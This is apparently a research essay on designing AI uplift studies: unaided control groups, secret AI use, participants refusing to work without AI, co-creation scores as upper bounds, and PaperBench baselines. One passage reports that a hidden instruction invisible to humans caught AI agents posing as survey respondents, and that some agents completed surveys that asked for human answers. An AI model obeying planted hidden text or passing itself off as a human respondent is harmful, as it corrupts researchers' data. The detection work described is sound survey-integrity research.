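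The observations were more useful. In an earlier version of the study, volunteers could talk to ChatGPT and show it their workspace on video. ChatGPT repeatedly told them to press a red button on equipment that didn't have one. Many found the voice and video distracting and went back to text. ChatGPT o1 seemed to avoid the mistake about the equipment, but its long answers slowed people down. A chat log would include the instruction about the red button, but researchers would have to know the equipment to notice the mistake, and be in the room to see the confusion it caused.

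Romero-Severson and colleagues recommend that several observers take notes independently and describe what participants do instead of guessing what they think. They also recommend dividing the task into parts that participants can attempt even after failing an earlier one, and recording the number and type of mistakes in each. This is good advice for large studies too, because an explanation of how AI helped or failed may still be useful after the tested model is out of date.

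They go further and argue that formal hypothesis testing makes no sense for uplift studies, because people differ too much and the outcome is too hard to measure. But large differences between people are a reason to include more participants, and without a comparison, observers may find a convincing explanation for an effect that doesn't exist. The programmers studied by Becker and colleagues thought AI had made them faster when it had slowed them down, so an observer who relied on their comments would have got the direction of the effect wrong.

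### A minimum record

A study that can't log everything can still collect the items in this table at little cost.

| When | What to record | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| After every task, in both arms | Whether the person used AI at all, with examples such as chatbots, coding assistants and search summaries | The two shares in the formula |
| After every task with AI | Each tool, the model if the person knows it, the type of subscription and the date | Linking the result to the models of the time |
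| After every task with AI | Which parts of the work AI helped with, from a fixed list such as planning, searching, drafting and checking | Showing what people gave to the AI |
| After every task with AI | The most important step in the solution, and whether the person or the AI suggested it first | A rough idea of who contributed what |
| When the person hands in the work | Exported chats from an account they used only for the study | Checking the answers |
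| In a random sample of sessions | A screen recording, with consent | Estimating how often the answers are wrong |

Asking participants after every task what they used leaves them less time to forget. The questions should be worded the same way in both arms, and participants need to know that their answers won't affect their pay. The list of uses should explain each category. *Understanding Student Use of Large Language Models Across Computer Science Subfields* asked students whether the LLM had acted as an assistant, a peer or an expert, and could not determine whether different answers reflected different use or different ideas of what the words meant.

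Even a few recordings help. If 18 of 30 randomly chosen people in the co-creation arm use AI on screen, the 95% interval for the share of the whole arm using AI runs from about 42% to 78%. If nobody in the unaided arm uses AI, the 12-point difference then implies an effect of use between roughly 15 and 28 points. This range doesn't account for sampling error in the 12-point difference. Because the people recorded are chosen at random, researchers can also compare their scores with those of unrecorded people to see whether being watched changed the results, though 30 recordings would reveal only a large change.

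## Keeping an unaided group

An unaided group can fail in two ways. Its members may use AI anyway, which researchers call contamination, so the group isn't really unaided. Or people who rely on AI may decline to join a study that could take it away from them, which leaves a group that follows the rules but doesn't represent the people the researchers wanted to study. A stricter ban can prevent more secret use but also put off more recruits.

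### What secret AI use does to the numbers

Suppose again that 60% of the co-creation arm in the invented study use AI and gain 20 points each. If 20% of the unaided arm secretly do the same, the access-and-use formula gives a difference of (0.6 − 0.2) × 20 = 8 points instead of 12. Contamination shrinks the difference most when few people use AI even with permission. If everyone in the co-creation arm had used it and gained 12 points each, the same 20% contamination would have reduced the difference only from 12 points to 9.6.

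Secret use also raises the unaided average from 50 to 54, so the AI working alone (66) seems to lead unaided people by 12 points instead of 16. Both errors understate AI's ability, which is the more worrying mistake in a study of dangerous skills.

Researchers can correct the result if they know how many people broke the rule. Multiplying the observed 8 points by 0.6/0.4 gives back the 12, provided the rule-breakers gained about as much from AI as other users. Some of the practitioners interviewed by Paskov and colleagues suggest finding out how many people broke the rule by offering an amnesty after the study, in which participants can admit to using AI without losing pay.

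They also suggest removing the rule-breakers from the data, which is riskier. Suppose the rule-breakers are 20% of the group and would have scored 40 unaided. The remaining 80% then average 52.5, and the measured effect is 9.5 points. If the rule-breakers are stronger and would have scored 60, the rest average 47.5 and the measured effect is 14.5 points. Removing people after random assignment makes the two groups different. This is probably a real problem, because people who use AI against the rules do seem to differ from the rest. In Xu and Malkin's drone survey, 67% of suspected AI users passed a simple reading check, compared with 91% of the others. It is safer to keep everyone in the analysis and apply the correction.

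People in the unaided group can also get help from an LLM indirectly, for example when a friend in the other group passes on what a chatbot said. Paskov and colleagues call this a spillover, and it is most likely among people who share a classroom or laboratory. Scheduling the groups at different times and recruiting people who don't know each other make it less likely.

### How often it happens

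One interviewee expected more cheating in these studies than in drug trials, where the control group probably can't get the drug. Measured rates of cheating vary widely.

In Active Site's laboratory trial, 4 of the 76 people in the group without LLMs (5%) admitted in an exit survey that they had used AI, each in at most a quarter of their sessions. Leaving them out changed none of the conclusions in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. The true share could be higher, but even if 20% had used AI as much as the LLM group did, the measured effect would have shrunk by only about a fifth, which is too little to explain why the trial found no large benefit.

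Becker and colleagues checked 54 screen recordings from their study of programmers and found forbidden AI use in 3 of them, also about 5%. The programmers knew they were recording themselves.

In 2023, Veselovsky and colleagues estimated that 33% to 46% of paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk used LLMs for a text-summarizing task. This estimate is still cited, but it covers one platform and a task that LLMs do especially well. The newest figures for Prolific are much lower. Sehgal and colleagues found AI help in 1% of submissions, with no detectable rise between December 2022 and February 2026. But rates differ greatly between platforms, and Xu and Malkin's survey found 8% on Prolific and 84% on Mechanical Turk.

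The 1% rate is a poor basis for planning an evaluation, because most Prolific studies are ordinary surveys, where workers gain little from using a chatbot. Sehgal and colleagues found more AI help in longer and better-paid studies, and evaluation tasks tend to be both. Workers also risked little by using AI, since researchers paid in all 60 cases where the instructions clearly banned it and a payment decision had been made. Prolific's AI detector covers only open-ended questions, while about half of the AI-assisted submissions involved multiple-choice answers, ratings or other fixed formats. Screening workers could help more than screening answers, because excluding the 5% of workers with the most AI-assisted submissions would have cut the rate from 1.0% to 0.4%.

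Workers might also send an AI agent in their place. Agents still make up no more than about 1% of respondents on most platforms, according to research that Sehgal and colleagues cite. Rilla, Nussberger and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate*, had nine agents complete the same survey 40 times each, and no single check caught them all. The bot test reCAPTCHA flagged two agents on every run, a log of paste events caught another two, and an instruction invisible to human readers caught the other five. Together, the three checks would have exposed every agent on every run. But nobody had tuned these agents to avoid detection, and the tests date from early 2026. Cost is unlikely to deter anyone, since the most expensive agent cost $1.81 per survey and the cheapest ran on a home computer for the price of the electricity.

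### Enforcing the ban

The cheapest way to keep a group unaided is to ask participants not to use AI. Xu and Malkin showed one group of Prolific workers a page explaining why human answers mattered and asked them to agree to work without AI. Suspected use fell from 4 people in 50 to none in 50, though the difference could be due to chance. A request can also deter some AI agents. In tests from February 2026 where the survey asked for human answers, Anthropic's Claude agent refused all 30 times, but Perplexity's agent completed the survey 7 times out of 30. A request means no one can claim not to know the rule, but it won't stop anyone determined to cheat.

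A network block like Active Site's has to be updated as new services appear, and it doesn't stop people from using AI on a phone with mobile data. AI is also hard to separate from ordinary software. Becker and colleagues banned LLM-based autocomplete but allowed search engines, some of which use AI behind the scenes, so their no-AI condition was close to LLM-free but not entirely so.

**Supplied devices** make the block harder to avoid and the logs more complete. Active Site's participants could use their laptops only during study hours, so over the eight weeks they could have asked a chatbot at home in the evenings. Professionals also work more slowly without their usual tools, so both arms need the same equipment. Even then, the unaided arm may be slowed more, because an AI assistant could make up for some of the missing tools.

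**Supervised sessions** are the most reliable option for short tasks, because an observer can see a phone on the desk. They quickly become expensive, though, and Active Site's sessions added up to 156 hours per person. Paskov and colleagues describe a trade-off in which short, tightly controlled sessions protect the comparison but may not resemble real work, while long, realistic studies give people more chances to use AI or hear about it from others.

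Paying for good results encourages people to work as hard as they would in a real job, but it also gives the unaided group a reason to cheat.

**Human data from before 2023** include almost no help from chatbots, because ChatGPT appeared at the end of November 2022. But the comparison with today's participants isn't randomized, so differences in training, pay or effort would look like an effect of AI. If the tasks have been online since then, the answers may also be in LLMs' training data, which would inflate the scores of anyone using those models. Old data are most useful for checking whether a new unaided group was unaided. If the group scores far above similar people who did the same task in 2021, one possible explanation is that some members used an LLM.

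### When people refuse to work without AI

METR's two experiments with programmers show how quickly refusal can become the bigger problem. In the first, Becker and colleagues paid experienced developers $150 an hour to work on software projects they had contributed to for five years on average. A coin flip decided whether they could use AI, and when they could, most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. AI made their tasks take 19% longer. The developers had expected it to shorten the tasks by 24%, and afterwards believed it had shortened them by 20%. Economists had predicted a saving of 39%, and machine-learning researchers 38%.

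Becker and colleagues adjusted the 19% figure for task difficulty. The raw averages differ by 34%, but random assignment put slightly harder tasks in the AI condition, judging by the developers' own forecasts of how long each task would take. They found evidence that the developers' deep knowledge of their projects, the size of the projects and the unreliability of the AI contributed to the slowdown. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions.

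The table compares this result with those of the follow-up by METR (2026). By then, many programmers had started using agents such as Claude Code and Codex.

| | First experiment | Follow-up: returning developers | Follow-up: new developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | 16 | 10 | 47 |
| Tasks | 246 | More than 800 together with the new developers | See left |
| Pay per hour | $150 | $50 | $50 |
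| Change in time per task with AI allowed | +19% | −18% | −4% |
| Confidence interval | +2% to +39% | −38% to +9% | −15% to +9% |

METR distrusts the follow-up's estimates mainly because some developers refused to do tasks without AI. More developers than before said they were unwilling to do half of their work without it. After the first experiment, one of the 16 participants had already said they would probably not take part again for that reason. Of the developers who joined the follow-up, 30% to 50% said they held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting anything that would take 2 hours with AI but 20 without it. Another compared working without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to Uber.

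Suppose every developer has ten tasks, and AI shortens eight of them by 5% and the other two by 60%, for an average saving of 16%. If half of the developers hold back the two tasks on which AI helps most, the average saving on the submitted tasks falls to 11%. It falls further if developers who gain more than average also stay away from the study.

Developers held tasks back before the coin flip, so the tasks in the two conditions were still alike on average. The experiment could therefore give a fair estimate for the tasks that people were willing to do without AI, but a poor one for their work as a whole. Leaving tasks unfinished after the flip is more damaging because it affects the comparison itself. Some developers were less likely to finish tasks they were assigned to do without AI, and one finished none of them. If they gave up on the slowest ones, the no-AI condition looks faster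 than it was, which again hides some of the benefit of AI.

METR concludes that its estimates probably understate the speed-up. A reasonable objection is that developers held back tasks on which they expected AI to help, and the first experiment showed that their expectations could be badly wrong. If those expectations did not predict the actual speed-up at all, the tasks they held back would have been no different from the rest, and losing them would have caused no bias.

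*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalyses the follow-up data and estimates a speed-up of 6% overall, but 12% for tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. This suggests that the developers' guesses had some predictive value, and it supports METR's view of the direction of the bias. The reanalysis can't show how large the bias is, because the data don't include the tasks that developers were most reluctant to do without AI.

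METR had also cut the pay by two thirds, and it thinks this contributed to the refusal, along with AI having become more useful. The recorded times are less reliable than in the first experiment, because some developers worked on something else while an agent was running and found it hard to say how long each task had taken.

### Measuring without an unaided group

Three of the six ways forward that METR has proposed keep a group of people who work without AI. One is to run shorter, more intensive experiments and possibly pay participants more. That pay could have to be high. In a survey of 349 technical workers from early 2026, METR (2026) asked what they would sacrifice to keep their AI tools for one month, and the median answer was 29% of their salary. METR considers this weak evidence, partly because some people named more than their whole salary. It also expects randomized trials to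 become more expensive, since the extra time needed to do a task without AI keeps growing.

Another option is to randomize developers instead of tasks, so that each person works with AI throughout the study or not at all. Developers then couldn't hold back tasks to avoid doing them by hand. But they would risk losing AI for the whole study, so more would refuse to take part, and the estimate would be less precise. The third option is to give everyone the same fixed task. This also prevents people from choosing what to submit, but the work studied isn't their own.

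The other three proposals have no unaided arm. They are to analyse data from ordinary AI use, test agents by themselves, and use better questionnaires. METR's survey is an example of the last. The median respondent said AI made them three times as fast, and between 1.4 and 2 times as valuable, depending on how METR worded the question. The developers in the first experiment had overestimated the benefit by about 40 percentage points, so these estimates need a large downward adjustment. METR's own employees, who know about that result, gave the lowest estimates of any group.

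METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) used internal data, staff surveys and about 15 interviews, because a comparison with people working without AI was hardly an option. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace, with a range from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). Comparing Anthropic with its own past has the same weakness as using old human data, because other things changed as well, and METR could only tentatively put AI's share of the current acceleration at about 80%. Outsiders can't easily check this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

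METR's newest experiment gives every participant AI, which avoids the problem of people refusing to work without it. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants were randomly assigned Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6 and had eight hours of active working time to speed up a program for fine-tuning a model. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as people with Opus 4.6 got in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

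This design avoids two of the follow-up's main problems because nobody has to give up AI and everyone does the same task. However, the 1.8 figure applies to only one task. It compares two fixed systems and doesn't show how much faster either group was than people with no AI.

A post on the forum LessWrong, *we need to get serious about uplift studies*, proposes something similar as a routine, with engineers doing a fixed set of tasks with each new coding agent. The post estimates that 50 tasks of about an hour each would cost roughly $10,000 per model, or perhaps ten times as much with experts in a valuable field. Each round would need engineers who hadn't seen the tasks, and a random share of them would have to use the older agent, to separate the effect of better agents from that of more skilled users.

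### Unaided or working as usual

These difficulties raise the question of whether people without AI are still the right comparison. The best source on how practitioners see this is an interview study by Paskov and colleagues, led by researchers at the think tank RAND. The 16 interviewees worked on studies in fields such as biosecurity, programming and law. Some of their control groups had only basic internet search, while others had different software or could consult human experts. The interviewees' arguments support two positions, though the interviewees themselves didn't divide into two camps.

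An unaided group remains the only clean reference point. "No LLM" means roughly the same thing from year to year, whereas "the AI people normally use" changes every few months. One interviewee warned of a "boiling frog" problem, in which the reference point moves so gradually that nobody notices how far abilities have risen. Suppose unaided people score 50 on a task, people with open access to AI score 62, and a new model each year raises the score with AI by 3 points. A study that compares each new model with the tools people already have will report a gain of 3 points every time. After five years, people with AI score 77, which is 27 points above the unaided group, yet none of the five studies has reported a large effect. If the task is a step towards a biological weapon, the 27-point gap matters more than any single year's gain.

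The second position is that the right control is now work as usual, with AI included. Few programmers will go back to working without AI, so few employers need a result measured against unaided programmers. A company deciding whether to buy a new assistant needs the 3 points, and so does a developer asking what a release would add to the models already available. Paskov and colleagues point out that outdated baselines produce comparisons that no longer reflect realistic conditions. People are also more willing to join such a study, and the ban is easier to enforce, because the control group gives up only the new system, which they usually couldn't get before its release anyway.

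Supporters of this position can add that the unaided arm is less stable than it seems. Becker and colleagues note that developers who use AI for a long time may lose some of their skill at working without it. AI would then appear increasingly helpful even if it never improved, because the people in the unaided arm would be getting worse. The unaided arm also tests people in their first days without a familiar tool, and they might do better after a few months of practice.

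An as-usual control also has serious drawbacks. Differences between the arms are smaller, so they are harder to detect. With 100 people per arm in the invented study, the 95% interval for a 3-point gain would run from about −1 to 7. "As usual" also means something different for each participant, so the result can't be interpreted without a record of which tools the control group used and when.

The interviewees mainly advise choosing the control that fits the decision and stating exactly which technology or way of working the AI is supposed to replace. They would also like standard control conditions for common settings such as academic research, to make studies easier to compare. Matching the control to the decision favours an unaided arm for questions about absolute ability, such as whether novices with AI can do something dangerous, and an as-usual arm for decisions about buying or releasing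 a particular system.

It helps that an unaided arm is often easiest to keep where it matters most. Novices in a laboratory have no habit of doing that work with AI. In Active Site's trial, 12 of the 76 people without LLMs dropped out or missed too many sessions, compared with 13 of the 77 who had them, so losing access to LLMs doesn't seem to have driven people away once the trial had begun. (Some may have decided not to sign up because of the risk.)

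Where an unaided arm is no longer possible, researchers can link studies in a chain. Each study compares the newest tools with those from the previous study, and adding up the differences gives a rough total. Errors also accumulate, so with 100 people per arm in every study, the standard error is about 2.1 points for a single difference and about 4.2 for a total over four studies. The chain also works only if the tasks and the kind of participants stay the same, and if each control group uses the older tools about as well as the previous participants did.

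## When the result can be read as an upper bound

If people refuse to work without AI, researchers may be tempted to replace the unaided arm with the co-creation arm. They can argue that an AI system that beats people who had chatbots would surely have beaten the same people without them. The co-creation score then serves as an upper bound on unaided performance. This reasoning usually works, but readers can easily take "upper bound" as a stronger claim than the data support.

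### Three claims

| Claim | In symbols | Is it true? |
|---|---|---|
| (a) People with open access to AI score at least as high as the same people would unaided | O ≥ U | Yes, if access doesn't lower the average |
| (b) An AI that beats people with open access also beats unaided people | If A > O, then A > U | Yes, whenever (a) is true |
| (c) The co-creation score is the most that people with AI can achieve | No group with AI can average more than O | No |

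Claim (b) follows from (a) because A > O and O ≥ U give A > U. In the invented study, the AI alone scores 66 and the co-creation arm scores 62. Without testing an unaided arm, researchers could infer that it would score at most 62, and so that the AI leads unaided people by at least 4 points. They couldn't infer that the real lead is 16 points, because they wouldn't know that unaided people would score 50.

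The lead over the co-creation arm also provides a margin of safety, since

A − U = (A − O) + (O − U).

With A − O = 4, unaided people could match the AI only if access to AI had lowered the average by at least 4 points. If the AI led by 20 points, (b) would fail only if access had been very harmful.

If the AI loses to the co-creation arm, the result doesn't show whether it would also lose to unaided people. An AI that scored 56 would lose to the co-creation arm's 62 but beat unaided people's 50, while an AI that scored 45 would lose to both. Without an unaided arm, researchers couldn't tell these cases apart. In a study of dangerous skills, they might wrongly conclude that the first AI is still below human level.

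The invented study refutes (c). People with access to that AI could have scored 66 by handing in its answers unchanged, and 80 if they had always known whether to trust it or themselves. More training, better tools or a newer model could also raise their score above 62. Even the same model can do much better when set up differently. In *PaperBench*, the score of OpenAI's o1 rose from 13.2% to 24.4% when it was given different prompts and prevented from finishing early. The same change lowered Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score from 21.0% to 16.1%. People who prompt a model badly can likewise get much less help from it than it could provide.

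A safety team often wants an upper bound on what a novice could do with AI. A co-creation arm measures only what its members did with the tools they picked and the time they had, and others could do better.

### Ignoring a tool that doesn't help

The argument for (a) is that people can ignore AI. If a chatbot's answer looks wrong, they can carry on as if they had never asked, losing only the time they spent asking.

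Teams that can choose whether to use an LLM still have to notice when it isn't helping. The programmers studied by Becker and colleagues were free to stop using AI but had little reason to, because they didn't notice that it was slowing them down.

The version of the invented study with 100 right-or-wrong questions shows when poor judgment does harm. Only the person is right on 14 of them, and only the AI on 30. Suppose people can't tell who is right when they disagree with the AI, and side with it on a share f of the disagreements. They lose that share of their own 14 correct answers and gain the same share of the AI's 30. Their score is then

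O = (1 − f) × U + f × A,

a weighted average of the two separate scores. If f is one half, they score 58. Blind trust helps here because the AI is better than they are. If the AI alone scored only 40, the same blind trust would lower their score from 50 to 45, and (a) would be false. A weak AI is harmless only if people can tell when to ignore it.

But (b) would still hold, because an AI that scores 40 doesn't beat people who score 45. (b) fails only if the AI beats people with AI but doesn't beat unaided people, which means people with AI must score below both. Blind trust can't cause this if everyone trusts the AI equally often, because the score of people with AI is then a weighted average of the other two scores and can't fall below both.

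It could also still happen if people side with the AI mainly when the AI is wrong, or if the strongest people defer to it while the weakest ignore it. Teams might also lose so much time on prompting and checking that they finish less than the people or the AI would alone. This is the most worrying possibility on tasks with a tight deadline.

### What experiments have found

The main historical test of (a) is a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, which mostly covers AI systems older than LLMs. They looked for experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 that measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. Of 5,126 papers, 74 met their criteria, and these contained 106 experiments with 370 effect sizes.

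People working with AI scored an average of 0.64 standard deviations higher than people alone (95% interval 0.53 to 0.74), which supports (a). But they scored an average of 0.23 standard deviations lower than the better of people alone and AI alone (0.07 to 0.39). This counts against (c), since using only the better of the two would have given a higher score.

The results also depended on whether people or the AI performed better alone. Where the AI was better, people with AI gained 0.74 over people alone but fell 0.54 short of the AI. Where people were better, the combination beat them by 0.46 (0.28 to 0.66). The second result is the more demanding test of (a), because blindly trusting a weaker AI would have made people perform worse, so they must have had some ability to tell when it was wrong.

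The 2026 update by Vaccaro and colleagues found a similar overall gain for generative AI. But in experiments that also tested the AI alone, access helped a lot where the AI was stronger than the people, and not where the people were stronger. Perhaps people find an LLM's mistakes harder to spot because it writes so fluently, although the analysis didn't test this. The researchers call the comparison exploratory, since experiments with stronger people may differ in other ways too. The comparison doesn't show that AI made the stronger people perform worse, but (a) is least certain for experts working with a model weaker than they are.

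Neither meta-analysis tests free choice of tools directly. In more than 95% of the systems in the older one, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input. Participants in a co-creation arm can also avoid the AI altogether, which should make harm less likely. Vaccaro and colleagues mention that people sometimes rely on AI too much and sometimes too little. Only relying too much can make (a) false, because someone who ignores good advice still scores about as well as they would have unaided.

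An average over hundreds of experiments also can't guarantee that (a) holds for a particular task. The effects varied greatly in both analyses, and about 85% of the effect sizes in the older one came from tasks where people chose from a fixed set of options. People can lose time in more ways when writing a program or planning an experiment than when choosing from such a set.

Newer studies of LLMs mostly support (a). *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) compared novices who had LLMs with novices who had only ordinary internet access. Overall, LLMs raised accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, and on one coding task they raised the average score from 0.167 to 0.778. But on a set of long virology problems, novices with LLMs scored 0.534 and those without scored 0.582, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The researchers suspect that LLMs didn't help there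 because everyone had received the most important scientific paper, which left little for an LLM to find.

*Beyond Automation* (2026) tested all three conditions, so we can use it to check (b). The task was penetration testing, in which security specialists attack a system, with permission, to find its flaws. The 40 participants formed 20 matched pairs, and one person in each pair was allowed to use LLMs.

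| Condition | Score | Findings |
|---|---|---|
| People without LLMs | 26.75 on average | 62 different ones across the group |
| People who could use LLMs | 65.95 on average | 104 different ones across the group |
| AI agent alone | 76 | 22 |

Someone who saw only the last two scores would correctly infer that the agent beats unaided people. Its lead over them is 49 points, much larger than its 10-point lead over people with LLMs.

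The bound holds for the average, but not for every person or every part of the work. In 18 of the 20 pairs, the person with LLMs had both the higher score and more findings. The unaided group also made 16 findings that nobody with LLMs made, 11 of them of high or critical severity. A company that relied on the co-creation arm to show everything unaided attackers could find would have missed all 16.

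The same data show why the average isn't a maximum. The median score with LLMs was 56.5, below the mean of 65.95, so the top half of that group must have averaged at least 75. Some scores in that half were almost certainly higher than the agent's 76.

### The human baseline in PaperBench

*PaperBench* asks AI systems to replicate 20 papers from a major 2024 machine-learning conference without seeing the original code. For each paper, OpenAI's researchers and one of the paper's authors wrote a list of requirements, for a total of 8,316 across all 20 papers. An LLM judges whether an attempt meets each requirement, and the score is the weighted share of requirements met. An attempt can therefore earn points for good code even if it never reproduces the paper's results.

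The eight PhD holders and students in the human baseline had also passed a technical test. They made three independent attempts at each of four papers. OpenAI gave people the papers they felt most confident about and let them work as they liked, with or without AI. They worked part-time for up to four weeks. After the first week, OpenAI graded the attempts and let only the best one for each paper continue.

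The main comparison covers three of the papers, because work on the fourth ended after 24 hours. After 48 hours, the best human attempts scored 41.4%. OpenAI ran o1 for 36 hours, and it averaged 26.6% over repeated runs. The researchers concluded that AI models did not yet outperform the human baseline.

That conclusion is correct for this baseline, which is the best of three attempts by carefully chosen people who could use AI, not the performance of a typical unaided researcher. o1 lost to this group, but the result doesn't show whether it would have beaten an average PhD student working without AI. Nobody can work out how much taking the best of three attempts raised the baseline, because two of the three attempts at each paper stopped after a week.

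Selection probably doesn't explain the whole gap, though. OpenAI also ran o1 three times on each of the 20 papers, for 12 hours per run, and its average score was 24.4%. Counting only the best run on each paper would have raised this to 29.8%. A similar gain of about 5 points on the three papers would still have left o1 roughly 10 points behind the human attempts.

Secondhand descriptions of a baseline can leave out details. The human score of about 41.4% comes from the best attempts, and people could use ChatGPT and Copilot as well as the agents' tools. Weights & Biases, which makes software for machine-learning developers, described the figure as the average for human attempts and wrote that people had the same tools as the agents. A reader of that summary would think o1 had lost to ordinary, unaided experts.

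This matters for safety because OpenAI's researchers propose PaperBench as a way to measure the autonomy that several companies' safety frameworks address. A baseline raised by AI help and selection makes a model seem less capable than it would against unaided people. But an AI that beats such a baseline has beaten a higher score than the average unaided expert's, as long as (a) holds.

### The best of several scores

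The highest of several scores is usually well above the average, even if everyone is equally skilled and the scores differ only by luck. If scores follow a bell curve, the best of three random scores is on average 0.85 standard deviations above the mean. Its median is slightly lower, at 0.82. About 79% of individual scores fall below that level, so the chance that all three do is 0.79 cubed, or about one half.

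If individual scores have mean μ and standard deviation σ, the expected best of k is

μ + m × σ,

where m depends only on k. The table applies this to the invented study, in which σ is 15 and the AI alone averages 66.

| Number of scores (k) | m | Expected best, unaided | Expected best, with open access to AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 50 | 62 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 63 | 75 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 73 | 85 |
| 29 | 2.03 | 80 | 92 |

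The AI beats the average member of the co-creation arm by 4 points but loses to the best of three by 9 and to the best of 29 by 26. It even loses to the best of 29 unaided people, though it beats their average by 16. The same study could therefore produce the headline "AI beats people" or "people beat AI", depending on which human score the researchers report. (In a real test with a maximum of 100 points, the top scores would probably be closer together.)

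The 92 isn't unusual for a competition. The winner of AgentDS was the best of 29 teams, and TasteVal's baseline also used the best expert attempt at each problem.

*Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026) had people and LLMs decide whether "they" in a text referred to one person or several. Its first hypothesis, that an LLM would have the highest accuracy, failed because of a single person who came first. The best LLMs took the next few places and beat the other 72 people. If scores follow a bell curve, the best of 73 people should score about 2.4 standard deviations above average.

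In that study, the LLMs did all the items but no person did, so the researchers rescored the LLMs on only the items that the top-scoring person had done. That person still came first. Rescoring makes the comparison fairer, but it can't remove luck from the person's score, because the researchers picked this person after seeing who had done best.

A second test would show how much of a top score was luck. If half of the variance in the invented study comes from luck and half from lasting skill, we would expect the best of 29 to score about 77 on a similar second test, not 92. An employer hiring the winner should therefore expect about 77. The same reasoning applies to PaperBench, where OpenAI chose the best attempts after one week. Their advantage at the end is smaller than 0.85 standard deviations unless the leader after one week would always have finished first.

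AI scores can have the same problem. If an AI has probability p of solving a task in one attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in k independent attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. With p = 10% and k = 16, that chance is about 81%. In its 2025 tests of GPT-5.2-Codex, OpenAI counted a simulated network attack as passed if any of 16 attempts succeeded. For PaperBench, it reported the results of single attempts.

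The best of several attempts can be the right measure if someone can use the best one and discard the rest. Picking the best is easy with code that has to pass a test, and harder with medical advice, where it may be that nobody knows which answer was best. The comparison is fair only if both groups get the same number of attempts and some realistic way of picking the best, or if both are scored on their average.

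### How the bound ages

The co-creation score depends on which models people could use at the time. PaperBench's participants could use versions of ChatGPT and Copilot from early 2025 or earlier, and AI has improved a lot since then. In August 2026, Qwen, a Chinese AI developer, published scores for several newer models on PaperBench Code-Dev, an easier version that checks the code without running it.

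| Who did the work | Score for code | Judge |
|---|---|---|
| o1 (2025) | 43.4% | o3-mini |
| Best human attempts, AI allowed (2025) | 72.4% | o3-mini |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 64.8% | Claude Opus 4.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 80.3% | Claude Opus 4.6 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 88.8% | Claude Opus 4.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 90.5% | Claude Opus 4.6 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 93.0% | Claude Opus 4.6 |

The right human score to compare with the AI's 93.0% is 72.4%, not 41.4%. The best human attempts met 72.4% of the requirements for code, weighted by importance, but only 20.4% of those for running it and 8.9% of those for matching the paper's results. Using 41.4% would make the AI's lead look two and a half times as large as it is.

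Even the lead of about 21 points over 72.4% is uncertain. The documentation for a public version of *PaperBench* asks users to compare models only under the same judge, and a different judge graded the human attempts. OpenAI found that o3-mini judged code less accurately than the other types of requirement. The human score also comes from only three papers. The original code for almost all the papers has been online for years, so newer models may have seen it in training, which OpenAI's researchers had warned could become a problem.

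If the judges are roughly comparable, (b) suggests that the best models now write this kind of code better than unaided machine-learning PhDs. The models beat selected attempts by people who had AI help, and the average unaided person would probably have scored lower than those attempts.

An old co-creation score can still be an upper bound on how well unaided people do, provided their skills haven't changed much. It is much weaker evidence of what people with current tools can do. Someone repeating the human attempts today could use Qwen3.8-Max or GPT-5.6 Sol, and could match the model's score by submitting its code unchanged, so the table doesn't show that AI now beats people who use AI.

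Suppose a new model scores 80 alone in the invented study. It leads the old co-creation arm by 18 points, which is good evidence that it beats unaided people. But if the same participants used the new model, they might average 76, and the model's lead over people with AI would be only 4 points. Researchers who report the 18 points as a lead over "people with AI" should also state when those people worked and the best models they could use.

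High scores for code also don't mean that AI can replicate whole papers. OpenAI's test of GPT-5.2-Codex covered the full task, but it used only ten papers, and the model couldn't browse the web, while the human participants could. PaperBenchX, a separate benchmark, requires complete and reliable replications. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, fully replicated 13 of its 93 papers (13.98%), according to 量子位's *ChatGPT踢到铁板了！能破解千禧数学难题，但论文复现率低至13.98%？* (2026). This figure isn't comparable with the human 41.4% either, because PaperBench gives points for partial success. A new comparison would need AI systems working alone and people using today's tools to attempt the same papers, under the same judge.

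## Scoring the work, sizing the study and wording the claim

The judges in PaperBench work through a detailed list of requirements. Essays, product ideas and research plans usually have no such list, so someone has to decide how good the work is, and signs that an LLM helped write it can sway that decision.

### Hiding who used AI

The bias can go either way, because some judges mark down anything that sounds like a chatbot and others like fluent prose. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025), AI models and expert writers imitated well-known authors, and readers preferred the AI's style for 29 of 30 authors. (These models had trained on the authors' books, so an ordinary chatbot might do less well.)

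Suppose judges recognise half of the AI-assisted work in the invented study, where 60% of the co-creation arm use AI. If they take 5 points off each piece they recognise, the arm's average falls by 0.6 × 0.5 × 5 = 1.5 points, and the effect of open access shrinks from 12 points to 10.5. If they instead add 5 points to each of those pieces because the text reads well, the effect grows to 13.5.

Labels can matter even more when the judge is an LLM. In *The human-authorship halo* (2025), judges chose between a human-written and a GPT-4 version of a short story in each of 30 styles. For the Cockney style, one of the most extreme cases, AI judges picked GPT-4's text 59% of the time without labels, 23% with correct labels and 90% with swapped labels. Human judges picked it 63%, 48% and 60% of the time. With about 30 people per group, the smaller differences between the human groups could be due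 to chance.

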